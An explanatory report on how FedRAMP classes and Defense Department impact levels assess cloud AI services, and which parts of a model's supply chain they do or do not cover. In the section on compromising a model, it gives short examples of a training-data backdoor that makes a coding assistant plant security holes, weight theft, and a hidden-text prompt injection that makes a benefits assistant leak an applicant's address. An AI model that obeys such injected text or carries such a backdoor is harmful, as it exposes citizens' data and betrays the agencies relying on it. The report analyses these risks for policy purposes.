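# What FedRAMP and Defense Department Impact Levels Certify About AI Models

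## How the US government approves cloud AI services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of the cloud services that US federal agencies use. The White House Office of Management and Budget created it in December 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of a vendor instead of each doing its own. Congress wrote the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 and housed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many government contracts.

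FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information on an agency's behalf. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), a memo from the budget office's director to every agency, excludes search engines, social media and services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk. The program does cover an AI chatbot into which civil servants paste drafts, case files or code. In FedRAMP's early years, agencies mostly wanted to rent servers. The memo pushed the program toward the much larger market for finished applications, and in August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services (FedRAMP, 2025). The first condition for priority was that a service have ordinary business-software features, such as single sign-on and role-based access.

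### The control catalog and the people who check it

FedRAMP assessments are based on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for all kinds of information systems. Each control is a safeguard with a code and a name. For example, AC-07, in the access-control family, covers unsuccessful logon attempts, AU-02 covers event logging, and AT-02 (02) covers training staff about insider threats. No system needs the whole catalog, so FedRAMP selects a list of controls, called a baseline, for each level of sensitivity. Higher levels have longer baselines, and the highest has more than 400 controls, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

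FedRAMP accepts two forms of evidence. On the older route, Rev5 (named for the catalog's fifth revision), the provider (the company that operates the cloud service) describes in writing how it meets each control. On the newer route, 20x, the provider demonstrates a set of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and supports them with measurements. For example, separate indicators cover restricting network traffic, logging changes, and adopting passwordless sign-in methods. FedRAMP is steering all providers toward 20x through its Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) reports that FedRAMP will stop taking Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 certifications on December 31, 2028.

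An approval involves four parties. The provider chooses the class of certification it wants, records its security decisions in a package of documents and applies. Under FedRAMP's certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026), the provider is accountable for everything in that package, even material a consultant supplied. An independent assessor, an outside firm that FedRAMP recognizes and the provider hires, tests the service. FedRAMP used to call these firms third-party assessment organizations, and the abbreviation 3PAO is still common. The assessor's work must be no more than three months old when the provider applies, and it typically recurs every year. FedRAMP then reviews the package as "the final assessor", a phrase from the glossary to its rules (FedRAMP, 2026). Finally, an official at the agency that wants the service decides whether the agency will run it.

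FedRAMP lists services in a public catalog, the Marketplace. Providers must be listed there before they apply, so a listing alone doesn't mean FedRAMP has certified the service. The entry's status line shows whether it has.

### Certification and authorization to operate

A FedRAMP certification, called an "authorization" before the 2026 rules, is FedRAMP's judgment that a service meets the program's requirements. An authorization to operate, or ATO, is an agency official's formal acceptance of the risk of using a system for that agency's work. Young states that FedRAMP's approval is "not an endorsement of a product or service". The agency gets a finished assessment, which the 2022 Act requires it to presume adequate for its own ATO at or below the level at which FedRAMP approved the service.

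An agency can set that presumption aside if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security than the package reflects, or if it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then does further work and issues a new authorization, it must document why the existing package fell short. An official who worries about something an AI service's package never addresses, such as a model that someone altered during training, therefore has to justify asking for more. If no official objects, the agency relies on whatever the assessor examined.

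The order of approvals depends on the path. On the agency path, a legacy arrangement available only for Rev5, a sponsoring agency completes its ATO and sends FedRAMP the signed letter, and FedRAMP then reviews the service. On the program path, FedRAMP certifies the service without a sponsor, and agencies issue their ATOs afterwards.

### From Low, Moderate and High to Classes A to D

For most of its history, FedRAMP rated services Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm a breach of their data would do. The 2026 rules use Classes A to D instead. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, matches Class B with the old Low, Class C with Moderate and Class D with High. Class C is the most common in the Marketplace.

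Class A, which has no older counterpart, is an entry level for providers that already hold a recent approval from another scheme. That approval is most often a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of how a company's security controls worked over several months. The provider must also address a short list of FedRAMP's own rules, including seven Key Security Indicators.

The table gives the main differences that FedRAMP's certification rules set out for the 20x route.

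| Class | Old level | Assessment by a recognized assessor | Automated checks behind each indicator | Past measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | optional | optional | optional |
| B | Low | required | at least 1, recommended | recommended |
| C | Moderate | required | at least 2, required | 6 months |
| D | High | required | at least 4, required | 18 months |

FedRAMP can still certify a new service that lacks six or eighteen months of measurements if the service is already set up to collect them. FedRAMP defines a class as a category of assurance, and as the table shows, it asks for more evidence behind each indicator in higher classes.

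### How a model reaches a government user

Government users can get access to a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, by one of two routes. The developer, the company that trained the model, may run the assessed service itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform. OpenAI tells agencies that they can use GPT-5.5 in this environment and inspect the assessment evidence in an online portal. The evidence includes the service's Minimum Assessment Scope, meaning the parts of the service that FedRAMP requires the assessment to cover.

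Alternatively, a cloud company hosts the developer's model inside one of its own approved services, usually in a region reserved for government customers. Agencies can use Anthropic's Claude this way through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that agencies could use Claude in Bedrock at FedRAMP High and at impact levels 4 and 5, two of the grades that the Defense Department sets on top of FedRAMP. Anthropic now also lists Claude as available through Bedrock in Amazon's Secret region. Anthropic, the developer, produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and Amazon, the provider, runs a copy of them.

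On either route, the approval applies to the service, so the same model can be approved in one place and not in another. According to Anthropic's support pages, Claude Enterprise bought through Amazon's online marketplace has no FedRAMP authorization, although Claude in Bedrock does. New models can also be added to a service under an existing certification. FedRAMP certified ChatGPT's service in January 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through that same service in August, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous digital attack.

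Some products combine models from several companies. CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* lists GPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity's own Sonar as choices in the company's government offer, so one provider supplies models from four developers.

### Where AI products stood in November 2026

Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform, which answers questions from live web searches, was the first service to earn a full 20x Class C certification under the Consolidated Rules. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* checked the claim against the Marketplace, which listed the service as certified at Class C, or Moderate. Will adds that the certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use it. Perplexity had held a limited pilot certification since February, but the sources disagree about its class. MeriTalk,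 relying on FedRAMP, calls it Class C, while the earlier Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, showed Class B (Low). Full certification under the final rules requires more assurance than the pilot did.

ChatGPT and Gemini for Government were still on pilot certifications, two of the 26 that FedRAMP granted while it was writing the final rules. FedRAMP's Marketplace lists ChatGPT as a "20x Pilot" certified at Class C (Moderate) on January 9, 2026, with one agency authorization. That count probably understates its use, because FedRAMP has said that the pilot products are widely used across government and that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace.

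Google's Gemini for Government has two FedRAMP approvals that cover different data. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* records a 20x certification at Class B (Low) from January 21, 2026. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* confirms this and adds that the product is also approved at High under Rev5, as one of the many services inside Google Cloud's certified boundary. Google Cloud tells agencies that the Class B certification covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, and directs those with Moderate or High data to separate deployment instructions. The overview also lists FedRAMP as the independent assessor for the Class B certification, so FedRAMP both assessed the product and issued the certificate, which the rules allow.

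Anthropic's own 20x application was at an early stage. Will counts it among nearly 100 products that have begun the process. Its FedRAMP Marketplace entry lists it as "Not yet certified", with no class settled and no agency authorizations.

xAI chose the slower road. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that the company was seeking FedRAMP High for its Grok chatbot with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor. The Marketplace list that FedRAMP showed in May had Grok for Government under Rev5 with no authorizations. The accounting firm Schellman estimates, in FedScoop's report, that the process could last a couple of years. If it did, xAI would miss the June 2027 deadline for Rev5 applications, so the company has to beat that estimate or switch to 20x.

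Certification status is a poor guide to which models agencies use. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found more than 400 uses that named a vendor in the agencies' AI inventories for 2025. OpenAI's models, including those inside Microsoft Copilot, accounted for 234, Google's products for 33, Claude for 26 and Grok for three. Reuters also reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration had since blacklisted Claude, so agencies may be barred from using a model even if its hosting arrangement is approved.

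### Three ways to compromise a model

The controls and indicators named so far apply to a service's accounts, networks and logs, and to the training of its staff. A model can be harmed even when all of these safeguards work as intended. Model-level compromise is harm to the model itself rather than to its servers, and it takes three forms.

Tampering means that someone changes the model or its training data before the provider puts the model into service. Suppose an attacker slips doctored examples into the training data of a coding assistant. The assistant writes sound code except in projects whose files mention a particular agency, where it leaves a security hole that the attacker knows how to use. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. The provider's servers would still be running exactly the file that the developer delivered.

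An outsider who steals a model's weights has a copy of the trained model. The thief might, for example, copy the file from the developer's research computers. The agency's chatbot would still work and no government documents would have leaked, but the thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions, alter it, and practice attacks on it in private before trying them on the agency.

An attacker can manipulate an AI model through its inputs without changing or stealing its weights. Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant to summarize incoming letters and draft replies. One letter contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to include the previous applicant's home address in its reply, and the assistant does so. Nobody guessed a password, and the assistant was authorized to open the record it disclosed.

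A FedRAMP or Defense Department assessor might find that one of these compromises has already happened or, less ambitiously, the assessment might require safeguards that would make one harder. Much also depends on where the harm occurs. Tampering and theft can both happen at the developer, before the model reaches the service that the provider submits for assessment, and on the hosted route the developer is a different company from the provider. A hostile letter, however, arrives through the certified service itself.

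## Which parts of an AI service FedRAMP assesses

The scope of a FedRAMP assessment determines whether the assessor examines the hosted weights or the developer's own computers. FedRAMP sets that scope with its Minimum Assessment Scope rule, which it wrote for cloud services in general and which does not mention AI.

### The two tests

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. Roughly, a resource meets the second condition if a fault or attack there could expose the data, corrupt it or make it unavailable. Together, these resources make up the "cloud service offering", which is what FedRAMP certifies.

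FedRAMP's definitions of the terms in these tests are part of the rule. An information resource is almost anything involved in the service, including hardware, software, employees, policies and information itself. Federal customer data is whatever an agency or its authorized users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account details, analytics and telemetry (automatic measurements of how the service is running) that the provider generates. To "handle" data is to do anything with it, from storing it to displaying it. Most of the hard cases in AI depend on the meaning of "likely", which FedRAMP defines as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", without giving a number.

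The provider applies the tests to its own service, and it has a reason to read them narrowly because it must secure, document and defend to an assessor every resource in scope. But the rule is an absolute requirement, so a provider that leaves out a resource that meets a test could lose its certification. FedRAMP also expects assessors to check compliance with every applicable rule, including this one, and to report disagreements with the provider plainly. An assessor could easily show that a provider had left out a database full of prompts. It is harder to disprove a claim that some distant system is not "likely" to affect agency data, because assessors mostly compare the provider's documents with the running service.

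The provider must also explain how information flows among the resources in scope and give each resource a security category, such as Low or Moderate. Parts of one service can have different categories. For example, a feature that only summarizes published press releases could be Low while the main assistant, which reads case files, is Moderate.

### Resources that belong to other companies

Most cloud services depend on other companies' services. When a third party's resource meets either test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, how it reduces the potential harm to agency data, and what compensating controls it has. For example, if a benefits office's assistant sends letters to an outside translation service, the assistant's provider might record that it sends only the body of each letter, that its own model translates some languages badly,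 that it removes names before sending the text, and that its contract requires the translation company to delete the text within a day.

The rule doesn't require anyone to inspect the translation company. FedRAMP defines a third-party resource as one that is "not entirely included" in the scope, which suggests that part of it is included. This seems to mean that the assessor checks the provider's side of the arrangement, such as the account, the settings and the connection. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), an earlier version of the rule, more explicitly required providers to include the "configuration and usage" of third-party resources.

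FedRAMP originally proposed a stricter rule. Its *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), a draft opened for public comment that April, would have limited the assessment to the provider's configuration and use of a service if that service already had FedRAMP approval. If the service had no approval, every aspect of it that met a test would have been in scope. By December 2025, FedRAMP was asking for configuration and usage in both cases, plus a written justification for unapproved services. The 2026 rule requires the same four pieces of documentation for both kinds of supplier.

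Under the draft, an assessor might have had to examine parts of an uncertified developer's own systems if supplying a model's weights counted as a service. Under the current rule, the provider describes its dependence on the developer and how it manages that dependence.

FedRAMP does not cover software that a provider supplies for an agency to install on its own machines, so it may cover only part of a product. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that agencies would soon be able to use the app for its coding tool, Codex, with OpenAI's FedRAMP account management and back-end systems. An app on an employee's laptop would normally be out of scope, but the OpenAI servers that receive the employee's code would be in scope because they handle that code. If an agency downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own servers, there is no cloud service for FedRAMP to assess.

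A provider may attach a supplement about out-of-scope resources if it clearly separates this material from the certified offering. The supplement could include a model developer's own report on how it trained and tested the model. Agencies could read the report, but FedRAMP would not have certified its contents.

### How the rule replaced the authorization boundary

Before this rule, providers drew an "authorization boundary" around their systems. Federal policy defines the boundary as all the components that an official authorizes together, except connected systems authorized separately. In the 2025 draft, FedRAMP argued that the idea came from traditional systems with a physical or logical perimeter and caused confusion in the cloud. An agency's boundary for a cloud service always includes things that belong to the agency, such as its network, so it never matched the boundary in the FedRAMP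 package. The draft replaced the boundary with tests that a provider, an assessor or an agency official could each apply.

FedRAMP also wanted assessments to cover less. According to its introduction, the 2026 rule is meant to help providers define scope "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review" of components that don't affect security. That aim is an argument against including a developer's training computers in scope.

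The draft protected "federal information", which includes information that anyone creates or collects for the federal government. In October 2025 FedRAMP replaced this with "federal customer data", the material that agencies supply, and described the update as having no substantive changes. The new wording may matter more for AI than FedRAMP intended, because a summary that a chatbot writes for an agency is clearly information created for the government but less clearly something that the agency supplied.

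The rule has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, and it applies to new Rev5 certifications from January 1, 2027. It also applies from January 1, 2027 to services already certified on either route, but they have a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after that day. With annual assessments, a Rev5 provider whose assessment starts in December 2026 could keep its old boundary until late 2027. Google's High approval for Gemini for Government is under Rev5, so its scope could be among those that change late. Rev5 providers have been allowed to switch early since January 2026.

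### A hosted model, part by part

Suppose a developer trains a language model on its own computers and gives a cloud provider a copy of the weights. The provider runs the copy in a region reserved for government customers, and a benefits office uses it to summarize applicants' letters. Neither company trains models on the office's data, and the developer can't see the prompts. Agencies use Claude through Amazon in much this way, and Anthropic's *Public sector FAQs* list Google's Vertex AI platform as a second host. The table applies the two tests to each part of the example.

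| Part | Likely to handle agency data? | Likely to affect agency data? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software, which loads the weights and passes prompts to them | yes | yes | clearly in |
| Hosted copy of the weights | yes, on every request | yes | clearly in |
| Stored prompts and uploaded letters | they are the data | yes | clearly in |
| Logs that contain the text of prompts | yes | yes | clearly in |
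| Logs that record only usage | no | disputable | arguable |
| Safety filters that screen prompts and answers | yes | yes | clearly in |
| The developer's store of weights | no | disputable | arguable |
| The training cluster | no | disputable | arguable, probably out |
| The training data | no | disputable | arguable, probably out |
| Developer's systems for models that the service doesn't offer | no | no | clearly out |

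The safety filters are clearly in scope because they read every prompt. If the provider forwarded prompts to a filter on the developer's servers, the developer would be handling agency data. The provider would then have to document the developer as a third-party resource in the certification package, even if the package left out the developer's weight store.

The rule includes metadata, such as usage logs, only where one of the tests applies. Suppose a log records that one employee in a fraud unit sent 40 prompts on a Tuesday night but doesn't record their text. Such patterns can reveal an investigation, and an intruder who can edit the log can hide a theft of real data, which are both reasons to include it. A reason to leave it out is that FedRAMP expressly excludes telemetry from federal customer data. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*,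 a legal commentary on the draft rule, singled out metadata as an area where the new approach differed markedly from the old one.

It is also unclear whether the model's answers count as agency data. A provider could argue that when an office submits a letter to be summarized, the office supplies the letter but the service generates the summary. But users normally keep their conversations in the service, and the definition covers what they store there. The question hardly matters for the provider's own servers, since answers pass through the same machines as prompts. It matters more for the developer's systems. If answers count as agency data, anything that makes them wrong damages the integrity of that data. If they don't, a tampered model could write false summaries without affecting any agency data, because the letters on file would be unchanged.

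#### The developer's weight store

The best argument for including the weight store is that the provider gets each new version of the model from it, so an attacker who altered a file there could change what the office runs after the next update. Updates can be frequent; OpenAI, for example, added GPT-5.6 to its government service in August 2026. The provider's build server, which turns source code into running software, would meet the impact test for the same reason.

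The argument for leaving the developer's store out is that FedRAMP's test is about what is likely, and a merely possible chain of events doesn't meet it. The hosted copy doesn't change when the store does, and the provider decides when to accept a new version. A broad reading would also be hard to limit. If the store is in scope because its files end up in the service, so are the systems of every company whose software the provider installs, which is the kind of expansion FedRAMP wrote the rule to prevent.

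The argument for inclusion is also weaker for theft than for tampering. A thief who copies the weights from the store has not read, altered or blocked any of the office's letters. The impact test covers harm to the agency's data, so the model's secrecy matters only if losing the model makes that harm likely. Showing this would require arguing that the thief could use the copy to prepare attacks on the service, which adds another uncertain step.

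#### The training cluster and the training data

The best argument for including the training cluster is that it has more influence over the model's behavior than anything else in the table. If someone interferes with training, it affects every copy of the model. But training ended before the service offered the model, and the cluster never connects to the government region. The cluster affects the benefits office only through the weights, and the hosted weights are already in scope. A provider could reasonably say that assessing the hosted weights is enough, but an assessor who examines a file of numbers can't easily tell how the developer produced it.

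The answer changes if the benefits office pays the provider to adjust the model's weights using 10,000 past letters. The computers used for the adjustment would clearly be in scope because they would have handled agency data. The adjusted weights would be in scope too, perhaps with a higher security category, since models can memorize parts of their training data.

Training data meets FedRAMP's definition of an information resource, because the definition includes information. An attacker who plants doctored examples in the training data can affect what the model later does with agency data. But a developer's collection may run to trillions of words, mostly from public sources. The provider must explain the information flows and security categories of everything in scope, and it could not do this for a collection it has never seen. The case for including training data is stronger for the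 much smaller sets of examples that developers write or select to shape a finished model's behavior, because few people produce them and each example has more influence.

#### What being in scope would change

On the hosted route, a ruling that the developer's systems are in scope would not require an assessor to examine the developer. Those systems would be third-party resources, so the provider would have to document its dependence on them, and the assessor would check its statements against the service that the provider runs.

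A developer that runs the certified service itself, as OpenAI does, has more at stake because it could not say that another company controls its weight store. If an assessor decided that the store was likely to affect agency data, FedRAMP's full set of security requirements could apply to it. OpenAI might still avoid those requirements, because FedRAMP's definition of a third-party resource depends on whether the resource is entirely in scope and doesn't mention ownership. Read literally, the definition could cover OpenAI's own research systems.

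In *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, OpenAI promises not to train models on customer data, which should keep its training cluster from meeting the handling test. Whether the cluster meets the impact test remains an open question. OpenAI's scope covers only its own service. Agencies that use its models through Amazon's GovCloud region would have to consult Amazon's documents, because Amazon is the provider there.

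### What the Key Security Indicators cover

Once a resource is in scope on the 20x route, the provider has to show that it meets the Key Security Indicators. In early December 2026, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) listed 46 indicators in ten groups.

| Group | Indicators | Example of what a provider must show |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | It reviews whether staff training works |
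| Change management | 4 | It logs and monitors changes to the service |
| Cloud architecture | 8 | It limits inbound and outbound network traffic |
| Identity and access | 6 | Users and devices can reach only what they need |
| Incident response | 3 | It writes a report after each incident |
| Monitoring and logging | 5 | It keeps tamper-resistant central logs |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | It can generate an up-to-date inventory of resources |
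| Recovery planning | 4 | It tests its ability to recover |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | It identifies and mitigates supplier risks |
| Service configuration | 8 | It encrypts information or protects it in another way |

None of the 46 mentions an AI model, model weights, training data or adversarial inputs. In them, "training" refers to courses for staff, and "model" refers to a scheme for granting access. FedRAMP's definitions mention generative AI once, in a note that bars providers from using its output as a factual record of a system's state. That note is about evidence and does not address services that consist of AI.

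General wording can still cover a model. The hosted weights are a resource within the service, so a provider should log version changes, restrict which employees can copy the file, and use cryptographic methods to check its integrity. An indicator on change management calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. It doesn't specify which kind of test a new model version needs, so a provider might satisfy it with thorough tests of the model's behavior or with a script that confirms the model loads and responds.

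The two supply chain indicators come closest to covering the model's developer. One requires the provider to monitor third-party software automatically for "upstream vulnerabilities", and allows it to do so through contracts that require suppliers to notify it. This works well for an ordinary software library, because researchers publish its flaws and assign them numbers, but less well for a model, since a deliberately planted flaw would not be on any published list.

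The other indicator is much broader. It calls for the provider to identify, review and mitigate potential supply chain risks, which a provider could take to include a careful review of how a developer trains and guards its models. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked 19 more controls from the federal catalog to this indicator, including SA-11 (01) and (02), on developers' testing of their own products, and SA-21, on the screening of developers. The text of this indicator gives an assessor the best support for asking a provider about its model supplier. However, FedRAMP lists these controls only as related to the indicator, which doesn't specify how deep a review must go or mention models.

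FedRAMP says the 2026 rules add hundreds of requirements for assessors to check in addition to the indicators, though it expects most of those checks to be quick. The rule sets in FedRAMP's 20x timetable cover topics such as cryptography, changes to a service, vulnerability reporting and communication about incidents.

### How FedRAMP chose which AI services to prioritize

FedRAMP has set conditions specifically for AI products, but they decided which products it would review first. The federal Chief Information Officers Council had asked for the priority that FedRAMP gave conversational AI in August 2025. FedRAMP published five criteria, and a service had to meet all of them:

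- The service has business features such as single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts and real-time analytics.
- The provider guarantees that it keeps customers' data separate and protected.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want the service, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's main schedule of contracts.
- The provider can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

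Only the data-separation criterion refers to the model itself. It requires that any model information derived from training on a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. This protects an agency whose records could leak through a model that learned from them. The criterion doesn't cover who trained the model, on what data, or how well the developer protects the weights. None of the criteria covers how the service responds to hostile inputs.

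A service that met these criteria still had to pass a 20x assessment, and GSA presented the initiative as a way to get AI tools to agencies faster, so it would be unfair to treat the list as a security standard for AI. The criteria do show what FedRAMP considered worth asking about AI specifically, and four of the five concern features, demand, purchasing and speed. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list.

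### What the Marketplace reveals about model suppliers

On November 2, 2026, FedRAMP (2026) added a "Third-Party Resources" tab to Marketplace product pages. The tab lists the third-party resources within a service's Minimum Assessment Scope and what the service uses each one for. FedRAMP links certified resources to their own Marketplace entries and lists uncertified ones separately. Before this change, readers had little chance of learning from a product's public entry which outside companies it depended on.

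The tab can show an AI product's upstream developer only if the provider has classified that developer as a third-party resource. Whether the provider should do so depends largely on how the product works. If the product sends an agency's prompts to the developer's servers, the developer handles agency data and belongs on the list. If the provider runs its own copy of the weights, it may treat the copy as part of its offering and list nobody, for the same reasons that the status of the developer's weight store is arguable. A developer's absence from the tab is therefore not evidence that the provider trained its own model.

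ChatGPT is a poor test of the tab because OpenAI trains the models it serves and has no upstream developer to list. Perplexity is a better test because it offers other developers' models as well as its own. Even a complete entry would show an agency only that the provider relies on a developer and for what purpose. The provider's mitigations and compensating controls are in the certification package, which agencies can request.

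GovRAMP, a program for state and local governments, asks about this more directly. In its AI Self-Reporting Addendum, published on July 24, GovRAMP (2026) asks providers to list every external AI model, programming interface or third-party AI service in their product, and to state whether each runs inside the provider's own environment or sends data to outside systems. It also asks whether the product's AI functions process customer data. A provider that hosts a developer's weights would have to name the model without first deciding whether the developer is likely to affect anyone's data. The answers are the provider's own statements.

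## What Defense Department impact levels add

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. It grades cloud services by impact level (IL), based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, lists the requirements for each level in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

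DISA issued that version in January 2025. The current one, Version 1, Release 7, dates from June 30, 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a briefing from a firm that helps providers prepare for assessments, finds that the release's main practical effect is stricter rules about staff.

### What each level requires

IL2 is for public information and other unclassified material that needs little protection, such as the contents of a recruiting website. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or policy requires agencies to safeguard. IL5 covers CUI that its owner thinks needs more protection, along with unclassified national security systems, such as those that support military operations. IL6 covers classified information up to SECRET. Above that, the intelligence agencies have their own approved cloud services.

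The table lists the levels as DISA defined them in January 2025 and the background checks for IL4 to IL6 that InfusionPoints reports from the 2026 release.

| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP baseline | Moderate | Moderate, plus department controls | High, plus department controls | High, plus department controls and a classified overlay |
| Other customers on the service | anyone | mostly governments and their contractors, behind strong virtual separation | federal only | federal only, on dedicated SECRET infrastructure |
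| How department users connect | internet | the department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | same as IL4 | the department's SECRET network |
| Nationality of staff with access | any | US persons | US persons | US citizens |
| Minimum background check | Tier 1 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified access |
| Buildings | Moderate physical rules | Moderate rules, plus department controls | High rules, plus department controls | approved for classified material |

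"US persons" are, broadly, citizens and permanent residents. The tiers are levels of government background investigation, and Tier 3 is the level used for a SECRET clearance.

The number of controls the department adds depends on both the impact level and the data. For example, an overlay for private information adds its own controls. Like FedRAMP's controls, the added ones come from SP 800-53.

### Provisional authorization and the component's ATO

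The department approves a commercial cloud service in two steps. First, DISA grants the service a provisional authorization, meaning that it considers the service secure enough for the department's data at a given level. Then the component that wants the service, such as the Navy or a defense agency, issues its own ATO.

For IL4 and above, a Defense Department component must sponsor the service. The provider's independent assessor tests the FedRAMP controls and the department's additions together, DISA's own assessors review the results and write up the risk, and DISA's authorizing official signs. At IL2, the department treats a FedRAMP approval at Moderate or High as an automatic provisional authorization. Schellman notes that DISA used to give credit for FedRAMP approvals only at IL2, but now also counts them toward the assessment at higher levels, though they don't complete it.

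DISA describes the provisional authorization as a partial acceptance of risk. The component's official has to build on it, and can ask for compensating controls if some remaining risk is too high for the work. A companion volume, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), covers the component's part of the process. Under the department's procurement rules, in *239.7602-1 General*, a contracting officer may normally buy cloud services only from a provider that already has a provisional authorization at the right level. This requirement does not apply if the department's Chief Information Officer waives it or if the service is private and runs in US government facilities.

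The department is stricter than FedRAMP about suppliers in one respect. FedRAMP requires a provider only to document its reliance on an uncertified service, but DISA assesses a supplier's unapproved cloud service as part of the provider's own. If a provider forwarded an Army office's prompts to the developer's servers, those servers would need a provisional authorization or an assessment.

A developer that only delivers a file of weights isn't running a cloud service, so this rule probably doesn't apply to it. DISA does extend its requirements to subcontractors with "the capability to affect the security" of the service, and a company that sends new weights every few months arguably has that capability. But that passage is about firms that maintain the provider's systems, so applying it to a model developer would be a stretch. DISA also reviews any change in the ownership of a provider, or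 of a cloud company underneath it, and asks for six months' notice, but the sale of a developer that only supplies weights would probably not trigger that review.

### What the additions do for a hosted model

Suppose an Air Force supply office uses a model at IL5 to summarize reports on spare parts, and the provider runs a copy of the developer's weights inside the approved service. Each of the department's additional requirements helps protect the reports, and most also help protect the weights.

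At IL5, DISA requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, so a criminal who rented a server from a large cloud company would be on different hardware from the supply office's model. However, a more general passage in DISA's guide accepts logical separation at IL5, and DISA marked the IL5 rules as under review. At IL4, the criminal and the supply office could share a machine, and the provider would have to show that neither could get into the other's data or virtual machines.

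The monitored gateway, which DISA calls a cloud access point, mainly protects the department's network from the cloud. It lets the supply office's requests out and the answers back in, and it blocks connections that start in the cloud unless someone has specifically authorized them. An intruder who took over the machine running the model would have trouble reaching the department's other systems. DISA states that the gateway does not protect the cloud application itself. Other customers can also reach commercial services approved at IL4 and IL5 from the internet, so the providers need their own defenses against attacks from the internet.

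DISA also expects an IL4 or IL5 service to keep working if the department disconnects from the internet during a conflict. An AI product that sent each prompt to the developer's public servers would stop working, which is a strong practical reason to keep a full copy of the weights inside the service.

The biggest changes in the 2026 release are to the staff rules. Under the January 2025 release, some staff could work on an IL4 or IL5 service after a Tier 2 investigation. InfusionPoints reports that Tier 3 is now the minimum for everyone with access to the systems, and that DISA counts all such people as administrators. The rule can also cover outside vendors and on-call engineers. The stricter minimum makes it harder for a spy to get a job handling the hosted weights.

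But the rule depends on who can log in to the service. A technician who restarts the supply office's servers needs an investigation. A researcher who chooses training examples for the model's developer has far more influence over what the model writes, but doesn't need an investigation if they never connect to the government service.

The rules on data ownership and encryption protect the reports more than the model. The department owns whatever its users place or create in a service, and the provider may use it only as the contract allows. This covers the summaries more clearly than FedRAMP's term "federal customer data" does. For finished applications, DISA also requires providers to encrypt stored customer data with keys that only the component controls. The weights normally belong to the developer, so this requirement doesn't cover them. It also exempts data that the service processes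 without storing.

IL6 adds the most protection. The service must run in a closed environment on dedicated infrastructure, with no route in from the public internet. A thief would have to get past cleared staff and into a building approved for SECRET material. A provider that runs an IL6 service on a defense site can't reuse its old drives at a lower classification. To offer the service, a company needs a facility clearance, which it can get only under a contract that involves classified work.

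### Copies of the model outside the enclave

An IL6 copy of a model may well be the best-guarded copy, but it is rarely the only one. The developer keeps its own copy and usually sells the public access to the same model or a closely related one.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and guarding the copy in an IL6 enclave, however well, doesn't protect the others. If the yearly chance of theft is 1 in 1,000 from the enclave and 1 in 20 from the developer, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 5.1 percent. A perfectly secure enclave would lower that only to 5 percent. The total risk therefore depends almost entirely on how well the developer protects its own copies, which the impact levels don't govern.

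An isolated enclave protects more when the department has its own version of a model. If a provider fine-tunes a model on SECRET logistics records inside an IL6 service, the fine-tuned weights exist only there. Someone who steals the original model from the developer doesn't get what the fine-tuned version learned from those records, which might be what an adversary most wants.

Isolation does not stop tampering that happens before delivery, because the provider deliberately brings the weights into the enclave as an approved update, along with any backdoor planted during training. A tampered model at IL6 would have great difficulty sending secrets out of its closed environment, but it could still leave a security hole in the code it writes or drop a critical line from a summary without any outside connection. The consequences grow as small staffs rely on models for long documents. Military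 Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the department's AI platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

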